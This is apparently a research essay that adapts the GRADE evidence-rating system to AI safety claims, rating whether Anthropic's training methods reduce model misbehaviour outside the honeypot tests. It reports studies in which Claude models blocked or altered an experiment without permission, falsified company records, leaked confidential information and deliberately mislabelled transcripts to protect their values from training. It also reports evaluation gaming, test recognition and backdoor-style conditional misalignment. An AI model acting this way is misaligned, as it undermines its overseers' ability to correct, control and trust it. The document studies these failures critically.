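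Evidence that has been rated down for indirectness can still be useful. One review team asked whether mechanical heart valves, which require long-term blood thinners, cause more bleeding than tissue valves in people on dialysis. Direct studies provided only very low-certainty evidence, so the team turned to five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, which found about three times as much bleeding with the drug as with a placebo. These trials provided moderate-certainty evidence even after a deduction for indirectness. But the early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as covid treatments also rested on indirect evidence, and it was misguided.

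### Do evaluations predict behaviour in use?

Reviewers would have to guess less about indirectness if they knew how well test results predict behaviour after release. *Pressure Reveals Character (2026)* cites the International AI Safety Report for the finding that models succeed less often on realistic tasks than standard benchmarks suggest. That finding concerns ability, and a model could be less able than its scores suggest without being less safe.

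OpenAI has measured how misbehaviour in tests relates to misbehaviour in use. Its researchers began publishing work in 2025 on production evals, which are built from real user conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published the most detailed study so far, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in June 2026. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations in total.

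For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of evaluations made from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases, little better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted it in 12.

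Whether a surrogate deserves one deduction or two depends on whether a change in the measurement is followed by a change in the outcome, and this result comes close to testing that. With only 13 cases, the true accuracy of the challenging prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. The prompts tested for forbidden content, not blackmail or sabotage, so the result does not transfer directly to Anthropic's honeypots. It does show that a developer's hard test cases can be a poor guide to change in ordinary use.

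One reason may be that models can distinguish such tests from real use. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

For GPT-5.4, forecasts made by replaying conversations were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more accurate where rates had changed substantially. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product.

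Outsiders can also use public data to estimate how often models misbehave in use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For recent GPT-5 models, the estimated rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. But in six categories closely connected with agentic work, such as misreporting whether a task was finished, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. Anthropic's honeypots are also set in agentic work, so the link between tests and use is weakest for the behaviour at issue.

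Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their WildChat replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. An encouraging interpretation is that ordinary chats and staged scenarios both measure a general tendency to behave well. The researchers do not know whether this is right, or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making things up, and provides little information about rare and serious ones.

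### What a replay of real conversations could show

These studies compare finished models and do not measure the effect of any training method. Anthropic could use the same technique to measure the effect of the difficult advice training, by replaying real conversations through Sonnet 4 with and without that training and comparing the rates of serious misbehaviour.

The difficulty is the number of conversations required. Take the invented baseline of 10 harmful acts per million uses, falling to 1.4 with training. At the usual error rates, the standard approximation gives:

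conversations per copy ≈ 7.85 × (10 + 1.4) ÷ (10 − 1.4)² ≈ 1.2 million

A large developer could do that, since OpenAI analysed a similar number. If the baseline were 0.1 per million, each copy would need about 120 million conversations. Williams and colleagues make the same point about catastrophic failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. In a table comparing the two approaches, OpenAI rates traditional evaluations as better for rare but severe risks.

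Agentic work is also hard to replay, because the model may try to read a file or send a message that the original conversation never involved. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a judge model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without that information.

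### New failures in Anthropic's later models

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues tested for failures in new high-stakes scenarios and found four kinds. Three of these occurred in Claude models that had scored zero for blackmail, or in their successors. This is evidence that Anthropic's safety training did not generalise from the old honeypots to all agentic work.

In the first scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The Claude models never sabotaged the experiment in secret, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but they often blocked or altered it without permission and then told the team. The second scenario concerns a founder who is closing a start-up and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. Here the researchers counted how often the agent falsified company records. The third is set inside Anthropic,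 where the agent finds evidence that a published safety result is misleading and managers tell it to drop the matter. The researchers counted how often it sent confidential information outside the company:

| Model | Blocked or altered the experiment | Falsified records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
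| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The count of leaks does not include a subtler failure. In one run, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors and was blocked. It then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question that would expose the problem. She posted the question in a chat channel shared with researchers at other companies.

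The fourth failure involved no tools. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", and the researchers explained in the prompt that transcripts with that label would be used in training to discourage such refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label "compliant" in 74% of calls. When the researchers said instead that "compliant" transcripts would be used to discourage the behaviour, the figure fell to 3%. A stricter definition of the labels also lowered the rates for Claude models, to between 7% and 23%. Models from other companies gave false labels in about 1 to 14% of calls under the original prompt, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

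The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted those scenarios against particular models, including Opus 4.5, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures happen in use. The researchers also warn against using the results to rank models.

The study also did not test copies of the models without Anthropic's newer safety training, so it cannot show that the training failed. Opus 4.5 interfered with the experiment in 8 of 20 runs, but it might have done so in 16 without that training. Still, the study rules out the strongest interpretation of Anthropic's perfect blackmail scores, which is that its models no longer take harmful action on their own initiative.

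The models acted on ethical objections in the labelling task and in much of the interference with the experiment. More worryingly, training that strengthens a model's ethical reasoning could therefore make this kind of failure more common while making blackmail rarer, just as encainide suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased sudden deaths. Anthropic's constitution and its advice data also favour human oversight, which should make such failures less common. Running the new scenarios on Sonnet 4 with and without the difficult advice training would show which influence is stronger.

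### A scale from training to use

The following scale is a proposal and not part of GRADE. It orders situations by how far they are from the training, using difficult advice as the example:

| Step | Situations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same kind as in the training | A new user asks for advice about a dilemma |
| 2 | The same fault in a different format | The blackmail, sabotage and framing honeypots |
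| 3 | A wide range of other faults in simulations | The automated alignment assessment |
| 4 | Real conversations, replayed | Past Claude conversations answered by both copies |
| 5 | Use after release | Monitoring of live conversations |

Reviewers find the furthest step at which someone has compared models with and without the training. They do not rate the evidence down if the claim goes no further than that step. They rate it down one level if the claim goes one step further and two levels if it goes more than one step further. They can also rate it down one level each for a weak comparison, a changed recipe or a surrogate score, but the total for indirectness should not exceed two levels, the maximum in Core GRADE.

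The steps differ in size, and a reviewer could reasonably argue about where a particular test belongs. The order also does not hold for rare disasters, because a replay of ordinary conversations will probably miss them, while a staged scenario can at least provoke them. A claim about such disasters should require good results at both step 3 and step 4.

Anthropic tested the narrow claim, about Sonnet 4 in the honeypots, at step 2, so its rating is not lowered for indirectness and stays at moderate.

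The middle claim is about simulated work unlike both the training and the honeypots, which is step 3. The automated assessment reached that step, so the claim is not marked down for distance. The outcome is a problem, however, because the claim concerns the percentage of runs with a seriously harmful act, while the assessment gives an average score that mixes serious acts with minor ones. Sheahan and Carroll's caution about Petri's overall score also applies here and justifies taking off one level, although the rating was already very low and cannot fall further. Anthropic could avoid this deduction by publishing how many of each model's audits ended in a seriously harmful act.

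The broad claim covers ordinary use of any developer's models, which is step 5. The controlled comparisons stop at step 3, so the claim loses two levels. Its rating was already very low too, but even if Anthropic and other developers corrected every other weakness, this deduction would lower it from high to low. Better honeypots could not raise it. Replaying real conversations through copies of a model with and without the training would recover one of the two levels and give a first estimate of the baseline rate, which nobody has yet measured.

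## Rating up for large effects, dose-response and opposing bias

GRADE also lets reviewers raise a rating. Anthropic's reported falls in misbehaviour are large enough to make this tempting.

### The rules

Core GRADE allows rating up only for non-randomised evidence, which starts at low. Guyatt and colleagues set two conditions before a large effect can count. Reviewers must have found no reason to rate down for risk of bias, and the confidence interval must exclude values less extreme than the threshold. They then consider these increases:

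| Relative risk | Increase to consider |
|---|---|
| Between 0.5 and 2 | None |
| Below 0.5 or above 2 | One level |
| Below 0.2 or above 5 | Two levels |

The thresholds come from *GRADE guidelines 9* (2011), which described them as two-fold and five-fold changes in risk. Rating up by two levels raises non-randomised evidence to high, where a good randomised trial starts. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* urges caution when the outcome is subjective, especially if the assessors knew who had received the treatment.

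A dose-response gradient can raise the rating by one level. For example, each extra gray of radiotherapy after prostate surgery was associated with a 2% increase in relapse-free survival.

The fuller GRADE system has a third reason to rate up, when any remaining bias would have worked against the result. Observational studies of 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in non-profit ones. The non-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients, which should have made them look worse, so the true difference is probably larger than the studies found. GRADEpro suggests that reviewers might rate this evidence moderate. Core GRADE uses the direction of bias only as a reason not to rate down.

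### Why the thresholds are two and five

Guyatt and colleagues cite modelling studies which found that confounding (differences between the groups that affect the outcome) is unlikely to explain a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and very unlikely to explain one above 5 or below 0.2.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a drug has no effect on deaths, but 60% of the people who take it have a condition that triples their risk of dying, compared with 20% of those who do not take it. The drug will appear to raise the risk of death by this factor:

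(0.4 + 0.6 × 3) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 3) = 2.2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.6

Even if the condition multiplied the risk by ten and affected 90% of one group and 10% of the other, the relative risk would be only about 4.8. Investigators would seldom overlook a condition with such a large effect.

According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a very large effect might make reviewers more certain that there is "at least a small effect".

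### The thresholds applied to Anthropic's results

If reviewers looked only at the size of the effect, Anthropic's main results would earn these increases:

| Training | Misbehaviour | Relative risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honeypot refusals | 22% to 15% | 0.68 | None |
| Reasoned honeypot refusals | 22% to 3% | 0.14 | Two levels |
| Largest honeypot set, or difficult advice | 22% to about 1% | 0.05 | Two levels |
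| Constitutional documents and stories (blackmail only) | 65% to 19% | 0.29 | One level |

Some of these rating increases depend on how reviewers do the calculation. Guyatt and colleagues apply similar thresholds to odds ratios, whereas GRADEpro advises converting them to relative risks first. The fall from 65% to 19% gives an odds ratio of 0.13, which would raise the rating by two levels instead of one. Counting good behaviour instead of misbehaviour has the opposite effect. When misbehaviour falls from 22% to 3%, good behaviour rises from 78% to 97%, a ratio of only 1.24, which would not raise the rating.

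Rating up also depends on the precision of the estimate. With a baseline of 22%, a relative risk of 0.2 corresponds to a misbehaviour rate of 4.4%. If the rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single run at 3% would have an interval from about 1% to 5%. Because that interval includes the 4.4% threshold, the reasoned refusals would justify rating up by one level at most.

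Core GRADE would not allow any of these increases. The experiments start at high under the starting levels proposed earlier, and they have already lost a level for risk of bias. The size of the effect is also the reason the narrow claim lost only one level for risk of bias instead of two, so rating up for it would count it twice.

### Why a large effect does not show generalisation

GRADE's thresholds for large effects guard against confounding, which is not a problem when a developer compares two copies of one checkpoint. The main alternative explanation to real generalisation is that the model has learned to do well on the test or to recognise it, which could also produce a large effect. A model that refused blackmail only when it recognised a honeypot could have a blackmail rate of zero on every honeypot, as could a model that had become safer.

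The best evidence for this is that Kutasov and colleagues got equally good honeypot scores from two methods, but only the difficult advice method also helped on the broader assessment. A reviewer who started these experiments at low certainty, overlooked the risk of bias and rated up two levels would have high certainty in both methods. That rating would be badly wrong for one of them if the claim was that the training generalises.

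Researchers outside the large AI companies found a similar problem with models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code with hidden security flaws, with the flawed code making up only 20% of the data. Training on the flawed code alone can make a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. After training on the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%, more than 50 times higher than the standard questions had shown.

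Their experiments were small and artificial, and Anthropic did not train its models on bad examples in this way. But the results show that a model that almost never misbehaves on one set of prompts can still misbehave often on another.

Large effects can also disappear when a developer applies a method elsewhere. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine autonomous Claude instances achieved a near-perfect score on an alignment research problem in five days. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The instances had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

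### Coffee, smoking and honeypots

Roughly tripling the amount of reasoned honeypot refusals lowered misbehaviour further, from about 3% to about 1%. This looks like a dose-response gradient, but reviewers should examine it before accepting it. In *GRADE guidance 38*, Murad, Verbeek and colleagues (2023) list five things to check: the analysis, confounding, whether the gradient appears within studies or only between them, consistency across studies, and support from other evidence, such as a biological mechanism. They consider the first two the most important.

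A sound dose-response analysis needs at least three doses. In a review of the painkiller rofecoxib, the relative risk of heart and circulation problems was 1.33 at doses up to 25 mg a day and 2.19 at higher doses. Murad and colleagues consider a gradient based on only two doses "clearly less credible", and the honeypot result also has only two.

Confounding alone can produce a convincing dose-response gradient. In one study, people who drank one or two cups of coffee a day had 2.1 times the risk of pancreatic cancer of people who drank none. The figure was 2.8 for three or four cups and 3.2 for five or more. Later studies that followed people over time found that coffee was not the cause. The gradient came from smoking, which causes pancreatic cancer, because smokers drank about a tenth of a cup more coffee per day for each extra cigarette.

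In the honeypot evaluations, the amount of training data corresponds to coffee, and familiarity with the test corresponds to smoking. A model trained on more honeypots may become better behaved, but it also gets more practice at situations like the test, so both explanations predict a falling rate of misbehaviour. The comparison is imperfect because coffee did not cause the cancers, whereas the training did lower the honeypot scores. It is unclear whether the model learned to behave better in general or only in situations like the test.

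If more honeypot data made the model safer in general, misbehaviour should also have fallen in the broader assessment. Neither the smaller nor the larger set reduced it there, so reviewers should not rate up for this gradient.

Anthropic's constitutional documents are a better candidate for rating up on dose-response. The blackmail rate fell as the collection grew, across more than two sizes, and the documents looked nothing like the test. But the collections also differed slightly in content, and the researchers had used the honeypots to guide their work. The gradient would be more convincing if it also appeared on the automated assessment.

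Dubiński and colleagues report a dose-response gradient that did extend beyond the standard test. They trained GPT-4o on flawed code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. More conversations reduced misaligned answers both to the standard questions and to questions with the coding instruction. After 10,000 conversations, the rate was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding instruction, compared with 0% for GPT-4o before either round of training. The standard questions alone would therefore have overstated how completely the safety training removed the misalignment.

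Even a credible dose-response gradient supports only the claim that the training has some effect, however small. Murad and colleagues point out that air pollution can have such a gradient for heart attacks with a relative risk of just 1.01.

### Results against the developer's interest

Opposing bias, the third reason for rating up in the fuller GRADE system, can also apply when a study finds no effect. After early reports linked the MMR vaccine to autism, doctors might have been expected to over-report autism in vaccinated children. Systematic reviews still found no association, which makes the absence of a link more believable.

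Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found no improvement on the broader assessment after honeypot training, despite biases in its favour. This strengthens the conclusion that training close to the test generalises poorly, but adds little support for the claim that difficult advice generalises well.

Reviewers should also distinguish a bias, which pushes a measurement in a known direction, from an interest, which is only a motive and can be hard to determine. For example, the poor result for honeypot training made Anthropic's other method look better. A company can also gain credibility by admitting faults.

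The failure of the method the Claude instances devised is a clearer case, because it undercut Anthropic's own success story. Anthropic also declined to rely on Haiku 4.5's scores because the model had recognised the tests. These disclosures make the company's reporting more believable, but they are not evidence that a particular training method works.

A positive result that went against the developer's interest would be more useful. Suppose Anthropic spent months tuning its own method and a few days on OpenAI's, then found that OpenAI's did better on Anthropic's tests. The uneven effort should have favoured Anthropic's method, so the true advantage of OpenAI's would probably be larger than the tests showed.

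### Tests built afterwards by other people

A developer cannot fit its training to a test that does not yet exist, so a large effect on new tests by outsiders would be much harder to dismiss. Outside tests so far have not shown a large effect.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated research jobs at an AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the first production model to which Anthropic applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. But they found none by the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or by GPT-5, either. The relative risk would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An outside test can show a large effect only if models without the training sometimes fail it.

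Lynch and colleagues built a harder test, in which an agent objects to an experiment on a model. Five Claude models interfered without permission in 39 of 100 runs. Seven models from other developers did so in 61 of 140 runs, or 44%. The relative risk is about 0.9, well above the 0.5 needed for rating up.

The relative risk falls to zero when only covert sabotage is counted, because the Claude models never did it and the others did it 12 times. But Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 11 of those 12 cases, so the result mostly reflects one unusual model. The researchers also adjusted the scenario against particular models, so neither figure fairly estimates the effect of Anthropic's training.

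### Proposed rules for rating up

The following rules are proposals and not part of GRADE. They apply to evidence that started at low, such as comparisons between different developers' models, and only if reviewers have not rated it down:

| Reason | What the evidence must show | Maximum increase |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | A relative risk below 0.5 on tests that outsiders built after the training was complete, with enough training runs to exclude weaker effects | One level |
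| Dose-response | A gradient over at least three amounts of otherwise similar data, on tests unlike the training | One level |
| Opposing bias | A clear result despite known biases that would have pushed it the other way | One level |

A large effect can raise the rating by at most one level, because the stricter threshold of 0.2 came from studies of confounding. Nobody has done comparable work on how large an effect test-fitting can produce, or how often a large effect disappears on a new test. Developers and outside testers could begin to find out by publishing results for the same training on both the developer's tests and new ones.

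Controlled experiments that start at high do not need to be rated up, but good results on new outside tests would remove reasons to rate them down. If an outside group ran new scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the difficult advice training, a large difference would resolve the concern that Anthropic chose its dataset using the same honeypots it used to report success. Using a grader from another company would also resolve much of the concern about Claude judging Claude.

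## The complete rating and a set of adapted rules

The verdicts on each domain can now go into an evidence profile, the table in which GRADE users record every result and every deduction. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a global health network's summary of the last two Core GRADE papers, lists what readers need from such tables: relative and absolute effects, the certainty for each outcome, the reasons for it, and the finding in plain language.

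The profile needs one row for each version of the claim: narrow (Claude Sonnet 4 in the honeypots), middle (similar Claude models in unfamiliar simulated work) and broad (any developer's new models in actual use).

| Claim | Result | Effect | Certainty | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% | Relative risk 0.05, or 210 fewer bad runs per 1,000 | Moderate | Training on difficult advice likely reduces misbehaviour in these honeypots |
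| Middle | Best score for overall misaligned behaviour among the models compared | No rate of harmful acts, because the score is an average | Very low | It is very uncertain whether the training reduces seriously harmful acts in unfamiliar simulated work |
| Broad | None in real use | No baseline, so no absolute effect | Very low | It is very uncertain whether teaching models the reasons for good behaviour makes them safer in use |

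With high counted as 4 and very low as 1, the sums under the adapted rules are:

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk of bias | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Publication bias | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Inconsistency and imprecision together | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Indirectness | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Certainty | Moderate | Very low | Very low |

### The total under Core GRADE as written

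A reviewer who applied Core GRADE unchanged would first have to make two choices that its authors never had to consider. One is whether copying a checkpoint counts as randomisation. The other is whether the sample size is the number of test runs or the number of training runs. The ratings depend heavily on both:

| Reading of Core GRADE | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is not randomisation, so the evidence starts at low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
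| Copying counts as randomisation, and test runs count as participants | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Copying counts as randomisation, and training runs count as participants | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Adapted rules | Moderate | Very low | Very low |

On the first reading, the deduction for risk of bias is enough to give every claim the lowest rating, and it also rules out rating up for the size of the effect. On the third reading, nearly every study is small and run by the company with an interest in the result, so the narrow claim loses at least one level for imprecision and another for publication bias.

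The second reading, which is the most generous, gives the middle claim a low rating, which reviewers would word as "the training may reduce seriously harmful acts". The adapted rules are harsher here because they deduct for a comparison that nobody has repeated on a second model and for experiments that the developer may have left out. They are therefore not simply a more lenient version of GRADE for AI companies.

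### Judgments that change the level

One different judgement would change the narrow claim's rating. It would be high if a reviewer saw no serious risk of bias. It would be low if the reviewer took off two levels for bias, suspected unpublished repeats of the training, or thought that one or two training runs were too few. Starting the evidence at low instead of high would lower the rating by two levels.

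According to HIFA, high or moderate certainty typically supports strong recommendations, while low or very low certainty leads to conditional ones. A single disputed judgment that moves the rating from moderate to low could therefore change the advice to a developer who only wanted a better score on these honeypots.

Changing any single judgment would not change the other two ratings. To reach low, the middle claim would need a reviewer to withdraw two of its four deductions, and the broad claim would need three levels withdrawn. Whether the middle claim should lose one level or two for risk of bias was a close call, but the rating is the same either way. *Core GRADE 3* asks authors to acknowledge close calls about subgroups, and it would be sensible to mark this one in the profile too.

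Guyatt and colleagues suggest choosing between one deduction and two for imprecision by asking whether "likely" or "may" is the better message. The same question is a useful check on the total. "Likely" seems right for the narrow claim because misbehaviour fell so much. "Very uncertain" seems right for the middle claim because it covers models other than the one trained on difficult advice, though some readers will find it too harsh, since that model did best on the broader assessment.

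### Double counting

Adding up deductions makes sense only if each one represents a different problem. The same fact can often fit under two domains, as a trial of bowel cancer screening shows. Investigators assigned more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden to be invited for a colonoscopy or not. The invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never came. An analysis focused on Norway estimated a 45% reduction for those who attended.

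A person deciding whether to be screened wants to know what happens to those who attend. Guyatt and colleagues explain that the first figure is only indirect evidence of this, while the second is more direct but has a higher risk of bias. Reviewers can therefore count poor attendance as indirectness or as risk of bias, depending on which figure they use, but they should not count it as both for the same figure.

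The problem also arises in network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons of two treatments with indirect ones made through a third. When the direct and indirect estimates disagree, Brignardello-Petersen's *GRADE approach to rate the certainty from a network meta analysis* advises reviewers to find the cause so that they do not rate down twice for the same disagreement.

Double counting is especially easy when the evidence comes from a single developer, because the same company's choices affect every domain. The following test is a proposal, not part of GRADE. Reviewers imagine a repair that would remove the deduction in one domain. If it would also remove the concern in the other domain, there is one problem, and they deduct for it once, in the domain where the repair would be made. If the second concern would remain, there are two problems, and each can have its own deduction.

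| Fact | Domains it could fall under | Where to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the method, model and tests | Risk of bias, publication bias | Nowhere by itself, only through specific gaps in safeguards or reporting |
| The model recognises the test | Risk of bias, indirectness | Risk of bias if recognition may differ between the copies, otherwise indirectness |
| The developer chose the dataset by its honeypot score | Risk of bias, publication bias | Risk of bias |
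| The developer reports the comparison on only one model | Inconsistency, imprecision, indirectness | One deduction, in whichever domain the reviewer prefers |
| The effect is very large | Severity of bias, rating up | Once, as a reason to limit the deduction for bias |

Ownership gets no separate deduction because changing the owner would not fix the existing evidence. If Anthropic gave its honeypots to a university, the published comparison would still have uneven tuning and an unknown number of excluded runs.

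The middle claim passes the test because its problems are separate and deserve separate deductions. Regrading the transcripts with another company's model would deal with a grader that favours Claude's style, but an average score would still mix serious acts with minor ones. Even if an auditor confirmed that Anthropic had hidden no experiments, the comparison would still cover only one model.

The broad claim is less clear. It loses one level because developers got conflicting results and two because the tests are far from real use. If the benefit of the training shrinks as tests become less like the training, that distance explains the conflicting results, and the first deduction repeats part of the second. Removing the first deduction would raise the total from −1 to 0, but the rating would still be very low.

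### The floor

Three deductions bring evidence from high to very low, and further deductions don't change the rating. Under Core GRADE's usual limits, a body of evidence can lose two levels each for risk of bias, imprecision and indirectness, and one each for inconsistency and publication bias. If high counts as 4, the total can therefore be anything from 4 to −4, and the six totals from 1 to −4 are all rated very low.

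Concerns in one domain can sometimes lower a rating from high to very low. Schünemann, Neumann and colleagues (2022) describe scenarios in which reviewers should rate down three levels for imprecision alone.

Two invented studies of the broad claim show why this matters. The first developer registers its experiment, trains several copies, and has outsiders write and grade the tests. It has tried the method only on its own models and only in simulations, so the evidence loses one level for untested consistency and two for indirectness, and ends at 1. The second developer picks the best of many datasets by its honeypot score, grades the results with its own model, drops some runs without explanation, and trains only once. Its evidence loses the same three levels, plus two for risk of bias and one for publication bias, and ends at −2. Both scores count as very low, so the second developer saves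 a good deal of money without getting a lower rating.

The review of AI routing methods by Mai and colleagues has this problem. All its comparative claims ended at low or very low, and a weakly supported finding got the same very low rating as an untested guess. The finding, based on 672 studies, was a contrast between two families of query routers, and part of it remained statistically significant, though only just, after a correction for multiple comparisons. The guess was that fixes for one kind of routing system would work in the others. The reviewers had inferred this from which problems and fixes the studies mentioned together.

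The review also shows that reviewers need to state the starting level next to the result. Comparative claims start at low in its methods section, but every claim starts at high in the caption of its ratings table. The ratings match the listed concerns only if claims start at high. For example, the query-router contrast loses one level each for risk of bias, indirectness and imprecision, which takes it from high to very low.

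### Three remedies for the floor

The easiest remedy is to print the domain verdicts beside the level. GRADE users already record these verdicts, so this requires no new judgments, and a reader could see at once that the two invented developers had done very different work. However, people often quote the level without reading the verdicts.

A second remedy is to rate narrower claims. One such claim, between the narrow and middle ones, is that difficult advice lowers Sonnet 4's average score on the automated assessment. This is what Anthropic measured, so the claim loses no levels for indirectness or untested consistency. It would still lose one level for risk of bias and another for having so few training runs, so it would be rated low at best. Even a low rating would distinguish it from an untested guess. But a developer could use the same method to advertise a moderate rating for a claim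 too narrow to matter to customers. Reports should therefore always give the narrow and broad ratings together.

Reviewers could also add steps at the bottom of the scale, for example by dividing "very low" in two. Finer judgments have some support within medicine. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency overlooking OIS for imprecision* lists binary decisions among the problems GRADE users have, and shows how to judge the domains and the overall certainty on a continuum.

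However, readers know the existing four labels and would have to learn any new ones. New labels would also suggest more precision than the sums have. *GRADE-Leitlinien*, the German version of GRADE's guidance on overall ratings, describes the levels as discrete steps on an ordinal scale. Such a scale only ranks the levels, so a total of −2 does not mean twice as much doubt as a total of 0.

A better option is to keep the four labels and add the number of levels the evidence would have to regain to reach the next label up. The middle claim would then be "very low, two levels short of low", and the broad claim "very low, three levels short of low". A developer could then see how much work remains and see the effect of each repair, even when the label stays the same. Like the other changes here, this is a proposal and not part of GRADE.

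### The adapted rules

The GRADE Working Group's minimum requirements for saying that a review used GRADE include defining certainty consistently with the Group's definition and explicitly considering every domain. The rules below meet both requirements but change the starting levels and deductions, so they still need the label "modified".

| Topic | GRADE's rule | Why it holds or fails | Proposed rule |
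|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Any effect, or the smallest important one | Holds, but AI safety has no agreed smallest important effect | Any effect for claims about tests; for claims about use, a threshold set in advance by someone other than the developer |
| Starting level | Randomised trials high, other studies low | Fails because copies of a checkpoint are balanced without randomisation | High for well-documented copies that differ only in the training under study, otherwise low |
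| Risk of bias | Check each safeguard and whether its absence matters | Holds, but has no items for fitting the training to the test | Add items for equal tuning, training close to the test and leaked tests; treat a safeguard as missing if a developer that owns the tests does not report it |
| Weight of studies | More precise studies count for more | Fails because extra prompts are cheap | Weight studies by training runs |
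| Publication bias | Suspect it when studies are small and industry funded | Fails because it would apply almost every time | Suspect it when a developer does not account for experiments that could change the answer |
| Inconsistency | No deduction for a single study | Fails because repeating a study can only lower the rating | One level if the claim covers other models and nobody has repeated the comparison |
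| Imprecision | Count participants | Fails because runs of one model are not independent | Count training runs and distinct scenarios |
| Indirectness | Assume similar relative effects in different populations | Fails because effects vary between models and tests | One level if the claim goes one step beyond the tests, two if it goes further |
| Rating up | One or two levels for large effects | Fails because fitting a test also produces large effects | One level at most, on tests that outsiders built after the training |
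| Double counting | Find the cause before deducting twice | Holds | Use the repair test |
| Total | Nothing below very low | Fails because careful and careless studies get the same label | Add the domain verdicts and the distance to the next level |

Several of the proposed rules are meant to give more weight to evidence that requires effort or giving up some control, such as repeated training and outside tests, than to evidence a developer can produce easily, such as prompts and benchmarks.

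### What would raise each rating

The deductions also show what new evidence would be worth, provided that the results are favourable:

| New evidence | Levels regained: narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that outsiders write, keep secret and grade, run on copies with and without the training | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same comparison on a second Claude model, with several training runs on each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
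| Repeats by other developers that agree or explain the existing conflict | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An experiment registered in advance, or an audited list of all comparable runs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Real conversations replayed through both copies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A comparison of both copies in actual use | 0 | 0 | 2, including the level for replay |
| Released weights and training data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outside tests are the most worthwhile next step. For the narrow claim, new versions of the three honeypots would be enough to raise the rating to high, if the testers also measured whether both copies recognised the tests and reported every run. For the middle claim, outside testers would need to use different scenarios and count seriously harmful acts. Those tests would remove the deductions for bias and indirectness, raising the rating from very low to low without further training.

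No single item would raise the broad claim's rating. Even a comparison in actual use would leave it at very low as long as Anthropic's results conflicted with OpenAI's and neither company accounted for its unpublished experiments. All the other items together would raise it to moderate.

Releasing weights and data scores zero because it is not a result, but it could let other people produce the results in the other rows. The difficult advice set would be the most useful thing to release, since it is small enough for almost any laboratory to train an open model on it. Public test scenarios can leak into pretraining data, so outsiders should publish their results but keep at least some of the scenarios private.

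Unfavourable results would also be informative. If difficult advice made no difference on a good outside test, the estimate would change, and reviewers could become more certain that the training has little or no effect there. Developers who commission such tests have to accept that the results may increase certainty in a conclusion they do not like.

### Who could supply the evidence

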